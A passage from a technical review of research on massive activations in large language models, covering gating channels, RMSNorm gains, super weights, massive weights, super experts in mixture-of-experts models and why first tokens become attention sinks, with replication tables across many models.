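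The theorem holds for any input coordinate of any gated MLP, but massive activations result only if the columns add up to a vector with a few huge entries. To see whether coordinate 894 is special, Mao and colleagues calculated the coefficients α_j for all 2,048 coordinates of LLaMA-3.2-1B. For coordinate 894, hidden unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. They also used an entropy-based measure of concentration, which runs from 0 when the coefficients are evenly spread to 9.011 when only one is non-zero. Coordinate 894 has the highest score, 9.009, compared with an average of 2.908.

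The sum over 8,192 hidden units therefore reduces to column 1417 of the down-projection times x². The angle between that column and the predicted output is about a third of a degree. Unlike typical columns, it already has the shape of a massive activation, with most of its length in a few dimensions.

The team also tested the MLP with inputs unrelated to text. They drew every coordinate at random from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few very large ones, and gave each a random sign. The MLP produced massive activations when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742. The largest output ranged from about 40 with the least extreme random inputs to about 400 with the most extreme, which is similar to what real text produces in this model.

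These random inputs show that a large value in coordinate 894 is enough to trigger the MLP, but not that it is necessary, because other combinations of coordinates could have the same effect. The theorem does not settle this either, since it describes a limit. At the first token, coordinate 894 is far larger than any other single coordinate, but there are 2,047 others. If their typical size were only 0.2, together they would form a vector of length about 9, as large as coordinate 894 alone.

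Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis on five more models. In this table, the first four columns after the model names describe the gating channels, with whole layers counted from 1. The last two columns compare the vector of gate sums before and after SiLU at the first token. Both values would be 1 if SiLU were exactly the identity.

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Sign that triggers | Main hidden units | Cosine before and after SiLU | Length after SiLU ÷ length before |
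|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

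The hidden units are the most reliable part of the table. For LLaMA-2-7B, Oh and colleagues had already found the same two by a different method, which ranked hidden units by their size when the model processes a start token. The units listed for DeepSeek-R1-8B, 2427 and 198, also match the ones they found in Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a retrained version of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

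The evidence for the gating channels is weaker. To find the channel in each model, Mao and colleagues averaged the MLP's input over their random sequences, separately for the first and second tokens, and chose the coordinate where the two averages differed most. That coordinate distinguishes first tokens, but others may matter too. In QwQ-32B, several of the coordinates with the largest differences were massive dimensions, so the team chose the coordinate with the largest difference among the rest. They acknowledge that some models spread the effect over several coordinates or columns and may need an account with more than one channel.

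### Does SiLU act as the identity?

Mao and colleagues object that the quadratic account depends on an assumption that does not hold in most models. They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B, of the six models in the table, approximately satisfies it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had justified the assumption with a measurement on that same model.

The count of one in six depends on the cutoff, which Mao and colleagues do not give. DeepSeek-R1-8B is not far behind LLaMA-2-7B on either measure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and QwQ-32B, however, SiLU is far from the identity under any reasonable cutoff. It removes more than 80% of the length of the vector of gate sums and changes its direction almost completely.

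This failure matters less than it seems, because the comparison covers every hidden unit in the MLP and only a few of them produce the massive values. SiLU turns a gate sum of 5 into 4.97, a sum of −5 into −0.03 and a sum of 0.1 into 0.05. If thousands of hidden units have negative or small gate sums, SiLU changes the full vector a great deal. The quadratic formula for a massive dimension can still be accurate as long as the few hidden units that dominate it have large positive gate sums. The theorem about gating channels relies on the same approximation, treating SiLU as the identity wherever the gate is open.

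Ngnawé and colleagues tested the trigger direction without the assumption, keeping SiLU in the formula. Using only the model's weights, they searched for the input direction that gives the largest output in a massive dimension, with the sign that the model produces. They started the search from the eigenvector and from several random directions. In every model they checked, the search ended at a direction whose cosine with the eigenvector was between 0.999 and 1.000.

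Their figures for Qwen3-8B also provide a check on the formula. In the MLP of layer 7, the dominant eigenvalue for the massive dimension is 17.6, 41 times the next largest. With d = 4,096, the formula predicts a maximum output of about 72,100 when the input points exactly along the eigenvector. The real MLP, with SiLU included, produces 70,707, a difference of about 2%. The first token has a cosine of 0.46 with the trigger direction, for which the formula predicts about 15,300. This roughly matches the largest activation that Chen and colleagues measured in this model, 17,664.

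SiLU makes the MLP's output depend on the sign of the input. The quadratic formula gives the same output for a vector and its opposite, because squaring removes the sign. In the real MLP, reversing the input makes the large gate sums negative, and SiLU reduces them to almost zero. Ngnawé and colleagues saw this in the later MLPs that write massive values at image tokens. Along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, these MLPs wrote between −86,000 and −608,000 for one sign of the input and almost nothing for the other. The trigger is therefore a direction with a definite sign, which agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that each gating channel works in only one direction.

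Ngnawé and colleagues did not include the early MLPs of Qwen2.5-1.5B or QwQ-32B in this check, though SiLU is furthest from the identity there. Most of the MLPs they examined were the later ones that act on image tokens, and the clearest test of an early MLP acting on text was in Qwen3-8B.

The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. If an input has a large value x in coordinate i and small values elsewhere, then s·h is roughly s_i x, and the quadratic formula becomes λ s_i² x². The gating channel theorem describes the same growth with x². A gating channel can therefore be a coordinate in which the trigger direction has a large component. On this reading, the random-input test worked because moving the largest value into coordinate 894 turned the vector towards the trigger direction.

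The accounts differ on what happens when a first token's gating channel has an ordinary value. The massive activations should disappear if the single coordinate controls the jump, but the rest of the vector may be enough to produce them if the direction controls it. One of Mao and colleagues' own results favours the direction, since the attention sink in LLaMA-3.2-1B kept its full strength when they lowered coordinate 894 from about 8.8 to −2.5. However, the sink is only an indirect measure of the massive activations, because it can persist while they shrink.

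The quadratic account holds for the massive dimensions, where a few hidden units respond to a common trigger direction and their output grows with the square of the input's alignment with that direction. The broader claim that SiLU acts as the identity on the whole vector of gate sums does not hold in most of the models tested. The gating channel is best understood as a convenient marker of the trigger direction, and it is an unusually clear marker in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

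### How the RMSNorm gains add to the jump

The derivation above leaves out the learned gains of RMSNorm. To study what the gains contribute, Shi et al. first located the layer where massive activations emerge in each of ten models. They report layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but layer 2 is more likely, because Ngnawé et al. place the jump there in the same model, and Oh et al. and Mao et al. found it in layer 2 of close relatives.

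Shi and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B, where the jump is in layer 7, for a detailed analysis. They measured the length of each token's vector after the RMSNorm that precedes the MLP, with the gains included. The first token's vector was about as long as the others before layer 7, but much longer in layer 7. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before it applies the gains, so the first token's vector must have more of its length in dimensions with large gains.

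Two further measurements support this. In layer 7, the first token had a larger share of its squared length in the dimensions with the largest gains than other tokens did, and the distribution of its squared length across all dimensions was closer to the pattern of the gains. The MLP then concentrated the vector further. After each of the MLP's three weight matrices, the first token's values were concentrated in fewer coordinates than other tokens' values, and this difference was greatest in layer 7.

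The gains have a squared effect on the output because both the gate sums and the up sums include them. The trigger direction therefore depends on both the gains and the MLP's weights. When Ngnawé and colleagues left the gains out of the quadratic form, its eigenvectors were perpendicular to the true trigger direction. Including the gains restored the almost perfect match.

Shi and colleagues also removed the components of layer 7 one at a time. Without the MLP, the first token still developed elevated values in the middle layers, but these faded in deeper layers. Without the RMSNorm before the MLP, the massive activations remained throughout the network but were much smaller. Shi and colleagues conclude that the MLP generates the massive values and that RMSNorm controls their size.

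Removing RMSNorm also removes the rescaling to a fixed length, so the second result does not isolate the effect of the gains. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the first token's vector as it entered layer 7 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision model built on Qwen3-4B, and found a length of 20 to 34. RMSNorm without gains would increase that to about 51. Since the MLP's output grows with the square of its input, losing the rescaling alone would make the massive values roughly two to six times smaller.

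## Super weights, the single parameters behind the massive values

The down-projection matrix carries a few extreme hidden units into the massive dimensions. In November 2024, Yu and colleagues showed that setting a single entry of this matrix to zero can make a seven-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. They call such an entry a super weight and the massive activation it produces a super activation.

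### How to find a super weight

The search relies on the arithmetic of the down-projection. Let X_ik be the value of hidden unit k at token i, and let W_jk be the weight from hidden unit k to dimension j. The MLP's output in dimension j at that token is

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

If one hidden unit and its weight are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum, so Y_ij ≈ X_ik·W_jk. For example, a hidden unit of 500 and a weight of 2 contribute 1,000. A more ordinary pair, such as 0.1 and 0.02, contributes 0.002, and ten thousand of those add up to only 20. An extreme output therefore points to one weight, which the search finds in four steps:

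1. Run a prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of every layer's down-projection.
2. Find a layer where both are extreme. The position of the input spike gives the hidden unit k, and the position of the output spike gives the dimension j.
3. Set W_jk to zero and check whether the model still works.
4. Search the altered model again, and continue until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

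In Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B, only layer 3 has an extreme input to its down-projection matrix, at hidden unit 7003. That layer's output spikes in dimension 3968. The super weight is therefore the matrix entry in row 3968 and column 7003, written [3968, 7003].

Yu and colleagues use a single prompt because they hold that super activations do not depend on the text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using OLMo-1B and 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every sample, so the spikes come from the model and not from particular texts. However, the published list has only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so a weight can evidently produce a reliable spike without being a super weight.

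A single prompt can also give false candidates. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, adapted the published code to mixture-of-experts models. Some spikes appeared with the code's demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. After Wesel removed every candidate, some spikes remained at the input or the output of a down-projection, but not both. An output spike without a matching input spike probably comes from several hidden units together rather than from a single weight. Only the third step, zeroing the weight, shows whether a candidate is a super weight.

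### What happens without it

Yu and colleagues compared the effect of removing Llama-7B's super weight with that of removing its 7,000 other largest weights, some of which are larger than the super weight. The first seven rows of the table show percent accuracy on standard tests. For the last column, they removed the super weight but restored the super activation.

| Test | Original model | Without the super weight | Without 7,000 other large weights | Without the super weight, super activation restored |
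|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 | 26.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 | 54.63 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 | 56.93 |
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 | 61.70 |
| Winogrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 | 70.01 |
| Average accuracy | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 | 50.09 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 | 721 |
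| Perplexity on C4 | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 | 476 |

Removing the super weight halves the average accuracy to 35% and multiplies the perplexity on WikiText-2 by more than 200, while removing the 7,000 other weights lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. An average of 35% is close to guessing, which would score about 30% because most of the tests are multiple choice. On LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the last word of a passage without any options, accuracy falls almost to zero.

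Removing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%. The remaining quarter presumably comes from other hidden units that write to the same dimension.

Making the super weight larger barely changes accuracy. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3 in four models and reported the best factor for each. Average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B and by 0.1 points or less in the other three. They chose the factors using the same tests they report, so gains this small could be due to chance.

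The attention sink remains after removing the super weight, so Llama-7B's collapse is not simply due to losing the sink. Yu and colleagues had expected the sink to disappear, because super activations usually occur at the first token. It may persist because part of the super activation remains. If a value of 2,600 in LLaMA-2-7B fell by 75%, it would still be 650, while typical values are about 0.2. RMSNorm would still turn that token's stream into a vector with nearly all its length in the massive dimensions.

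### Restoring the super activation

The last column of the table shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because of the super activation. Yu and colleagues kept the super weight at zero but restored the super activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, which they count as recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy.

That figure is uncertain. Two of the seven scores, on HellaSwag and Winogrande, equal the original model's scores to two decimal places. On the other five tests, the model recovered between 17% and 43% of what it had lost. A copying error in the table seems more likely than a perfect recovery on exactly two tests. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%. The effect on perplexity looks even smaller. On a logarithmic scale, the restoration reversed only about 10% of the increase on either text collection.

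Most of the damage remains on any of these measures, so the super weight must also affect the model in other ways. It multiplies hidden unit 7003 at every token, so removing it changes dimension 3968 throughout the text. Some of those changes could be large. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, the first full stop also has massive activations, and restoring only the value at the first token would leave these reduced. The experiment does not separate the effect of losing a second spike from the effect of many small changes at ordinary tokens.

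Sun, Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B stops working without its massive activations. But when the super weight is removed from Llama-7B, restoring the largest massive activation is not enough to undo the damage.

### More stopwords in the output

Without the super weight, a model assigns more probability to stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks with little meaning of their own. Yu and colleagues averaged Llama-7B's predictions over 500 prompts from LAMBADA. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, the full stop's rose about fivefold, and the comma's rose about tenfold. They saw similar shifts in Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, while the probabilities of more meaningful words fell by a factor of two to three.

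In one example, given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", with a probability of 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords. The same shift would occur if the model had lost its ability to use the context, because the best guess without context is a common token. The low probability of 9.0% fits this simpler explanation, since the damaged model has no strong preference for any word. In a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, Wesel found that removing the super weights mainly raised the probability of the end-of-message token, by 16%. That token is common in chat data but is not a stopword. Showing that super weights specifically suppress stopwords would require evidence that separates this effect from general damage.

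### What the published coordinates have in common

Yu and colleagues published the positions of the super weights they found in nine models. The table gives them with layers counted from 1.

| Model | Layer | Dimension written to | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 3 | 2231 | 2278; 6939 |
| Llama-30B | 4 | 5633 | 12817; 17439 |
| Llama-30B | 11 | 5633 | 14386 |
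| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 2533 | 7890 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1764 | 1710; 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 269 | 7467 |
| OLMo-7B | 3 | 269 | 8275 |
| OLMo-7B | 8 | 269 | 453 |
| OLMo-7B | 25 | 269 | 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 525; 1113; 1693 | 808 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5 | 525; 1113; 1693 | 2723 |

Each model has between one and six super weights, all in down-projections. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B have them in the same places as in the original models. Yu and colleagues say super weights are always in an early layer, but OLMo-7B has one in layer 25 of 32.

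In LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the super weight writes to a dimension where the earlier survey found massive activations, in the same layer where the survey found that they first appear.

Several super weights often write to the same dimension. All four in OLMo-7B write to dimension 269, from four different layers, and all three in Llama-30B write to dimension 5633. These models use several hidden units to build up or maintain one massive dimension.

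Phi-3-mini also has the opposite pattern. Hidden unit 808 in layer 3 has three super weights, which write to dimensions 525, 1113 and 1693, and hidden unit 2723 in layer 5 has three more that write to the same dimensions. The six super weights therefore lie in only two columns, one in each layer's down-projection, as the quadratic account of the MLP predicts.

LLaMA-2-7B has only one listed super weight, [2533, 7890], but its column also has more than one large entry. Mao and colleagues found that column 7890 is one of two that dominate the output of the layer 2 MLP. They listed a column only if its cosine with the MLP's output at the first token was above 0.9 in magnitude. The two massive values in that output, in dimensions 1415 and 2533, differ by a factor of about 1.7, so a column that had a large entry for only one of them would have a cosine of at most about 0.86. Column 7890 must therefore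 have large entries for both.

Two other papers support this view. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports unusually large weights in this down-projection for dimensions 1415 and 2533. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) finds that most of the weights selected as critical by HASSLE-free, a compression method, are in the same columns as known super weights.

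A super weight is best understood as the most critical entry of a large column, which carries an extreme hidden unit into a massive dimension. The weight has its effect only because the gate and up matrices make that hidden unit extreme, which is why removing thousands of weights of similar size can be harmless. The published list probably omits some entries of this kind, because the search looks for the largest output value and can miss a smaller entry in the same column, such as the one for dimension 1415.

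### Massive weights

Oh and colleagues intervene one step earlier in the same pathway. Their "massive weights" are the rows of the gate and up matrices that feed the largest hidden units. Zeroing a hidden unit's two rows sets the unit to zero at every token, so its whole column in the down-projection has no effect, whereas zeroing a super weight removes only one entry of the column.

The two methods find the same hidden units. The top unit in Oh and colleagues' ranking is 7890 in LLaMA-2-7B, 7678 in LLaMA-2-13B, 7310 in Mistral-7B and 808 in Phi-3-mini, and each of these has a super weight in its column. The top unit in Mixtral-8x7B is also 7310, further evidence that Mixtral was initialized from Mistral's weights.

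Removing massive weights also damages models much larger than those in the list of super weights. Oh and colleagues repeated their Llama-3-8B experiment on two such larger models, either zeroing the rows of the top five hidden units or keeping only those rows. Perplexity and accuracy are again averages.

| Model | Layer | Perplexity: original / top five zeroed / only top five kept | Accuracy: original / top five zeroed / only top five kept |
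|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 5.4 / 7,707 / 6.9 | 80.1% / 38.9% / 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 3.6 / 1,135 / 5.8 | 81.3% / 38.1% / 76.4% |

In the 405-billion-parameter model, the five pairs of rows make up about 0.00004% of the parameters. Size alone evidently does not protect a model against losing a few hidden units.

Some other models are less affected. Zeroing the rows of the top 50 units lowers Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy but does not break the model completely, and Phi-3-medium is more robust than the smaller Phi-3-mini. Gemma 2 models lose almost nothing, even without the entire gate and up matrices of the layer in question, because their massive values grow over many layers, which makes any one early MLP less important.

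### Do newer models have super weights?

Subramanian and colleagues ran the largest replication, testing ten models in July 2026. They zeroed what they describe as the published coordinates in five models and the two largest weights in the other five.

| Model | Weights zeroed | How chosen | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | published coordinates | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
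| OLMo-7B | 2 | published coordinates | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | published coordinates | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | published coordinates | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | published coordinates | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | size | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
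| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | size | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | size | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five results confirm that a handful of weights can break a model, but it is unclear where some of the coordinates came from. Llama-3-8B is missing from both Yu and colleagues' list and the summary published by Apple, where most of them worked. For OLMo-7B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of the four listed super weights. They also say in one place that they chose the weights in the OLMo models by size, but in another that they used the published coordinates.

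*Superweight Surgery*, a blog post by an independent researcher, confirms one of the OLMo results in a separate experiment. Zeroing the single weight [1764, 1710] in layer 2 of OLMo-1B raised perplexity on part of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884.

OLMo-7B still answers 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly after its perplexity has risen more than 4,000-fold. The test only requires the model to rate the correct answer as more probable than the other choices, which it can do even when all of them have become very improbable. Perplexity is therefore the better measure of this kind of damage.

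Subramanian and colleagues' results on the other five models don't support their conclusion that the effect of super weights is not universal, because they did not use Yu and colleagues' method there. That method looks for spikes in activations. Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of large weights is harmless, even in a model that has a super weight. The five results do show that size is a poor way to find super weights, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing them has no effect.

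Evidence from other papers suggests that the five models differ. Llama-3.2-1B is a good candidate for a super weight, since a single hidden unit, 1417, dominates the output of its step-up layer. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to Llama-3-8B, which collapses without its top five hidden units. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mao and colleagues found three important columns, so removing one entry might not be enough. Gemma-2-9B may really have no super weight, since Gemma 2 models depend so little on their massive weights. The activation-based search would settle these cases with little more than a few runs of each model.

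*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) finds critical parameters another way, by multiplying each weight by its gradient, which measures how quickly the model's loss changes with that weight. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight changed by a small percentage. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 parameters chosen this way, or 0.5 in a million, reduced performance on most of the paper's tests to nearly zero. Zeroing the same number of the largest weights did far less damage.

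These parameters are probably not super weights in the original sense. Most of them are in the last layers, and breaking the model takes more than a thousand of them instead of one to six. The score is also based on a small change in each weight, so it can be inaccurate for a weight that does little harm until it is removed entirely. The experiment still shows that a newer model can depend on a tiny share of its parameters. As in the replication, choosing weights by size does not find them.

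### Super experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one or a few of these experts, which they call super experts, produce the massive activations (*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, ICLR 2026).

To find super experts, Su and colleagues recorded the largest output of every expert's down-projection. An expert qualifies if its largest output is in the top 0.5% and above a tenth of the overall maximum, and if it is in a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reach 744, 540 and 430, while the next reaches 63.5. The three are in layers 2, 3 and 4, and the massive activations grow in three steps as the first token passes through them. Mixtral-8x7B has a single super expert, in layer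 2, which Oh and colleagues had already identified from its massive weights.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token but spreads other tokens more evenly across experts. This guarantees that the first token reaches the experts that can produce its massive activations.

Su and colleagues then made the models skip their super experts whenever the router chose them. This eliminated the massive activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts had almost no effect on any of the models.

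| Model | Super experts | All experts | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 75.6% → 1.8% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is not comparable with the others because it comes from harder tests of mathematics, science and programming that require long answers. On a similar set of tests, with the model reasoning before it answered, the damage reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 69.4% to 4.0%. On one of the mathematics tests, the damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length.

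Removing a model's super experts raises perplexity much less than removing Llama-7B's super weight, so the model can evidently still predict ordinary text fairly well without them. For DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rises by only about 50%, yet the model solves almost none of the hard problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token after correct text, but in a long answer the model builds on its own earlier output, so errors can accumulate.

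The attention sink depends on the super experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, skipping them reduced the heads' attention to the first token by about 90%. In Llama-7B, the sink remained after the super weight was zeroed, but that was a smaller intervention because it removed only a single entry. Skipping the super experts removes every column that writes massive values.

Wesel tested whether single weights inside the experts are just as critical. All the mixture-of-experts models tested had spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Each of the three super experts that Su and colleagues found in that model contains one of its three super weights. Zeroing these weights also reduced attention to the first token, so a few single weights can affect the sink in some models.

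Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models avoid super weights because their training spreads tokens evenly across experts. Qwen3's developers balanced tokens across experts over a whole training batch instead of over small parts of it, which lets experts specialise more. This explanation is untested, since testing it would require training large models that differ only in how they balance tokens.

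## Why the first token and delimiters trigger the MLP

The step-up MLP produces massive activations only for a token whose vector lies close to the trigger direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, almost every first token meets this condition by layer 2, but almost no later token does. RMSNorm and the MLPs apply the same operations at every position, so the difference must come from attention, the only part of the model that combines information from different tokens.

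### Attention at the first position

Let h_1 be the first token's normalised vector, and let V_i and O_i be the value and output matrices of head i. Because of the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so the output of the attention block is

Σ_i O_i V_i h_1 = M h_1, with M = Σ_i O_i V_i

For a later token t, head i spreads its weight over all the tokens up to t, with weights a_ij, and the output is

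Σ_i O_i V_i ( Σ_j a_ij h_j )

The queries, keys and softmax have no effect on the first output. Only the matrix M remains, and it is the same for every prompt because it contains only trained weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed linear map moves first tokens towards the trigger direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, a first token passes through one such map in layer 1, then the layer 1 MLP, then another such map in layer 2.

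The algebra shows that every first token goes through the same linear map, but not that the map turns them all towards the trigger direction. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite outputs, so it cannot turn arbitrary inputs towards one direction. For this map to do so, the embeddings must already have something in common.

Measurements show that the vectors of different first tokens converge. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 texts through Llama-3.1-8B without a start token and compared each first token's vector with the average first-token vector across all texts. After two layers the cosine similarity was close to 1, although the texts began with different words. The vectors had already moved towards a fairly stable direction after layer 1, before any large values appeared.

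Yona and colleagues found an even clearer separation in LLaMA-2. After the first attention block, a plane divides first tokens from all others, and the row of W_gate for hidden unit 912 in layer 1 separates the two groups perfectly. They attribute this to a token's query in this block being nearly perpendicular to its own key, which makes the heads attend more to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output consists of its own value vectors, which are largely missing from the outputs at later positions. They saw this behaviour of the first attention block only in LLaMA-2, so other models may mark the first token differently.

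Averaging also makes the outputs at later positions shorter. Peng and colleagues model this by giving every value vector length 1 and splitting it into a part along a common direction u and a part specific to the token:

v_j = αu + √(1 − α²) s_j

If the specific parts s_j are random and independent, the expected squared length of an average with weights p_j is

α² + (1 − α²) Σ_j p_j²

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With α = 0.5 and equal weights on ten tokens, the length is about 0.57. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output of the first attention block has an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th.

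Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLPs detect this difference in length. The gap between the first two tokens is too small for that to be the whole explanation, especially in Llama-3.2-1B, where the lengths are 1.04 and 1.03. Their model also implies that averaging leaves the common part αu unchanged, while the token-specific parts cancel. The first token is more likely to differ in the direction of its output, since that output still contains the token's own part in full.

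### Almost any token will do

If position alone determined whether a token spikes, every vocabulary entry would become a spike token when placed first. In the full results of the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, nearly every entry did so in all seven models.

| Model | Vocabulary entries | Spike tokens in first place | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
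| LLaMA-2-13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

The meaning of a token therefore has almost no influence at the first position.

The exceptions, mostly rare characters, show that position is not quite sufficient. Their embeddings are still close to the random values they had before training. One would expect this of a linear map, which can steer embeddings that share a component learned in training, but a nearly random embedding lacks that component and ends up pointing in a different direction.

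### Whether the model needs a start token

Recognising the embedding of a special start token would be simpler for a model than recognising a position, and some models may do so. LLaMA-2 had little opportunity to learn this. According to Xiao and colleagues, its developers added the start token before cutting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

Peng and colleagues removed the start token from four newer models and measured the sink ratio at the first position.

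| Model | All layers: with / without start token | Layer 3 onwards: with / without start token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% / 89.4% | 95.4% / 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% / 79.5% | 91.5% / 90.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1% / 89.8% | 96.7% / 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% / 1.9% | 87.9% / 1.9% |

In the Llama models, the start token matters only in the first two layers. From layer 3 onwards, an ordinary word in the first position attracts attention from almost as many heads as the start token does.

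Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's different behavior to sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the first one eventually falls out of range. They conclude that Mistral relies entirely on the start token's embedding. However, they measured only the first position, and Mistral-7B also has massive activations at delimiters. Without a start token, the sink may have moved to a delimiter. Mistral's loss, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 2.44 to 2.39, so the model was evidently not harmed.

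Gemma 7B also seems to depend on its start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that removing the token made the attention maps much smoother, with the weight spread over many tokens.

A start token helps a model develop a sink sooner. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch, with and without one. After 20 billion tokens of text, the sink ratio was 36% with a start token and 10% without. After 100 billion, the ratios were 77% and 80%, and the two models performed about equally well on standard tests. A start token is therefore helpful in training but necessary only for models that have come to rely on it.

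### Isolating a later token

If the first token becomes a spike token because it attends only to itself, a later token under the same restriction should become one too. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* by blocking the 11th token in LLaMA-2-7B from attending to any earlier token, leaving the rest of the causal mask unchanged. The 11th token became an attention sink, and the same change had the same effect in Llama-3-8B.

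This is the strongest evidence that isolation is the cause, since the token's content and its place in the text did not change. However, the published result covers only the attention the token received, not the size of its activations. Other measurements by Li and colleagues make the link to massive activations likely. In the step-up MLP of LLaMA-2-7B, the first token's vector is well aligned with the gate row of hidden unit 7890, the unit whose column contains the super weight, and the token's W_up sum is very large. Later tokens have low alignment or a negligible sum.

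In a second experiment, Li and colleagues left the mask alone and changed the 11th token's attention output o directly. They calculated the average value vector μ over random text and moved the output away from it:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

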